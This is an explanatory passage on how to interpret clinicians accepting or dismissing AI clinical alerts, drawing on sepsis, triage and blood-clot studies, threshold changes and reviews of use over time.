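A trial in Thailand gives stronger evidence that an alert can change what doctors do. The review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reports that 68 per cent of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival when doctors had a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60 per cent under usual care. The trial assigned groups of patients at random, so the alert probably caused the difference. The alert may have persuaded doctors that a patient had sepsis, or just reminded them to prescribe sooner when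 they already suspected it.

### What a dismissed alert can mean

A log entry of "dismissed" is compatible with almost any level of confidence in the advice:

| Reason for dismissing the advice | Example | Clinician's confidence in the advice |
|---|---|---|
| She doubts the output | The alert rests on a faulty blood pressure reading | Low |
| She has better information | She has examined the patient and found another cause | Low for this patient, perhaps high for others |
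| She has already acted | She ordered antibiotics before the alert appeared | Possibly high |
| She thinks the treatment is too risky | She fears that a blood thinner will cause bleeding | Possibly high |
| She has no time | The alert appears while she is resuscitating someone | Unknown, because she never considered it |
| Local policy prevents her from following it | Only a specialist may start the treatment | Unknown |

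Suppose two doctors in the CLOT trial both accept the model's estimate that a child has a 5.4 per cent risk of a clot, and both expect a blood thinner to halve that risk. Treating 100 such children would prevent 2.7 clots. One doctor treats the child because she thinks the drug would cause serious bleeding in one child in 100, while the other declines because he thinks it would do so in four in 100. The log would record one acceptance and one override, even though both doctors have the same confidence in the model.

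The trial was too small to settle their disagreement. None of the 74 treated patients had a major bleed, but the true rate could still be as high as about 5 per cent. Walker and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that serious bleeding is unlikely when doctors choose patients appropriately.

Acceptance is just as ambiguous. TechTarget reports that UMass Memorial Health, a US hospital group, assured its nurses they would not get into trouble for overriding KATE AI, another triage tool. Without that assurance, a nurse might follow recommendations she doubts. In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, nurses describe seeing an imperfect product become policy. In such a hospital, nurses could be accepting recommendations more because they feel they have to than because they trust the tool.

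TechTarget also reports that a UMass nurse disagreed with KATE AI's rating of how ill a patient was, and the patient had a seizure about 20 minutes later. The nurse concluded that the tool had detected something she had missed, and a manager said that this won the staff over. A single case is weak evidence, because some patients will deteriorate after a nurse overrides the tool even if its rating is worthless whenever it differs from the nurse's. To judge the tool, the nurses would also need to know how often it had rated a patient as more urgent than they had and nothing had happened.

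Hospitals can ask clinicians to choose a reason when they dismiss an alert, which would identify some of the cases in the table. But busy clinicians may choose whichever reason is quickest to select, and "clinically inappropriate" could cover half the rows. Asking clinicians directly how likely the alert is to be correct would measure their confidence in it.

### When a hospital changes the threshold

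Software updates may also provide natural experiments. The simplest update is a new alert threshold, like the lower one at the Singapore chest X-ray clinic. Researchers can easily misread a comparison of acceptance before and after such a change.

Suppose a sepsis system produces 100 alerts a month, of which 40 are correct. The hospital lowers the threshold to catch more cases, and the system now produces 200 alerts, of which 50 are correct. Doctors who judge every alert correctly would confirm 40 per cent of them before the change and 25 per cent after it. In the log, this drop would look like a loss of trust, although the doctors' judgement had not changed.

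A fairer comparison of alerts before and after the threshold was lowered uses only patients whose scores are above the old threshold, because they trigger an alert in both periods. If doctors confirmed 40 of every 100 such alerts before the change and only 30 of every 100 after it, and the patients were otherwise similar, the additional alerts probably led doctors to dismiss some correct ones. The doctors may have stopped believing the alerts, or they may have had too many to read.

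### Use over months and years

Clinicians' responses can also change while the software stays the same. *A systematic review of clinicians' acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025) grouped 67 hospital studies by how long the system had been in use. In the first six months, clinicians often complained that they could not see how a system worked or that it slowed them down. Doubts about the accuracy of the data behind the recommendations rarely appeared until 7 to 12 months. In studies of systems that had been in use for two to five years, clinicians often said they combined the advice with their own judgement and rejected it when the two conflicted.

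Newton and colleagues take this as support for the theory that clinicians judge a system's limits better as they gain experience. The theory is reasonable, but rejecting advice that conflicts with one's own opinion is evidence of better judgement only if that opinion is usually right. The studies they cite for the two-to-five-year period also concerned systems that follow written rules, such as insulin dosing protocols. A doctor can learn the limits of a fixed rule more easily than those of a model trained on thousands of records.

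Only 13 of the 67 studies examined purely AI-based systems. Ten of these covered the first year of use, and two of the other three were about the same blood transfusion tool. The review therefore contains little evidence on how confidence in AI develops over several years.

Another weakness of the comparison over time is that the early and late studies mostly followed different systems in different hospitals. Hospitals tend to switch off systems that their staff dislike, so those still in use after five years are probably better than average. Clinicians' views could therefore seem to improve over time even if nobody had changed their mind. Newton and colleagues found few studies that measured acceptance of one system at several points in time, and they excluded 196 papers because they did not state how long the system had been in use.

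A more recent survey, *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*, covered nurses at nine emergency departments in Shanghai who had used the same AI triage system for at least three months. But it questioned each nurse only once and asked about her intention to use the system, so the results can't show whether her confidence in the system's recommendations had changed since she started using it.
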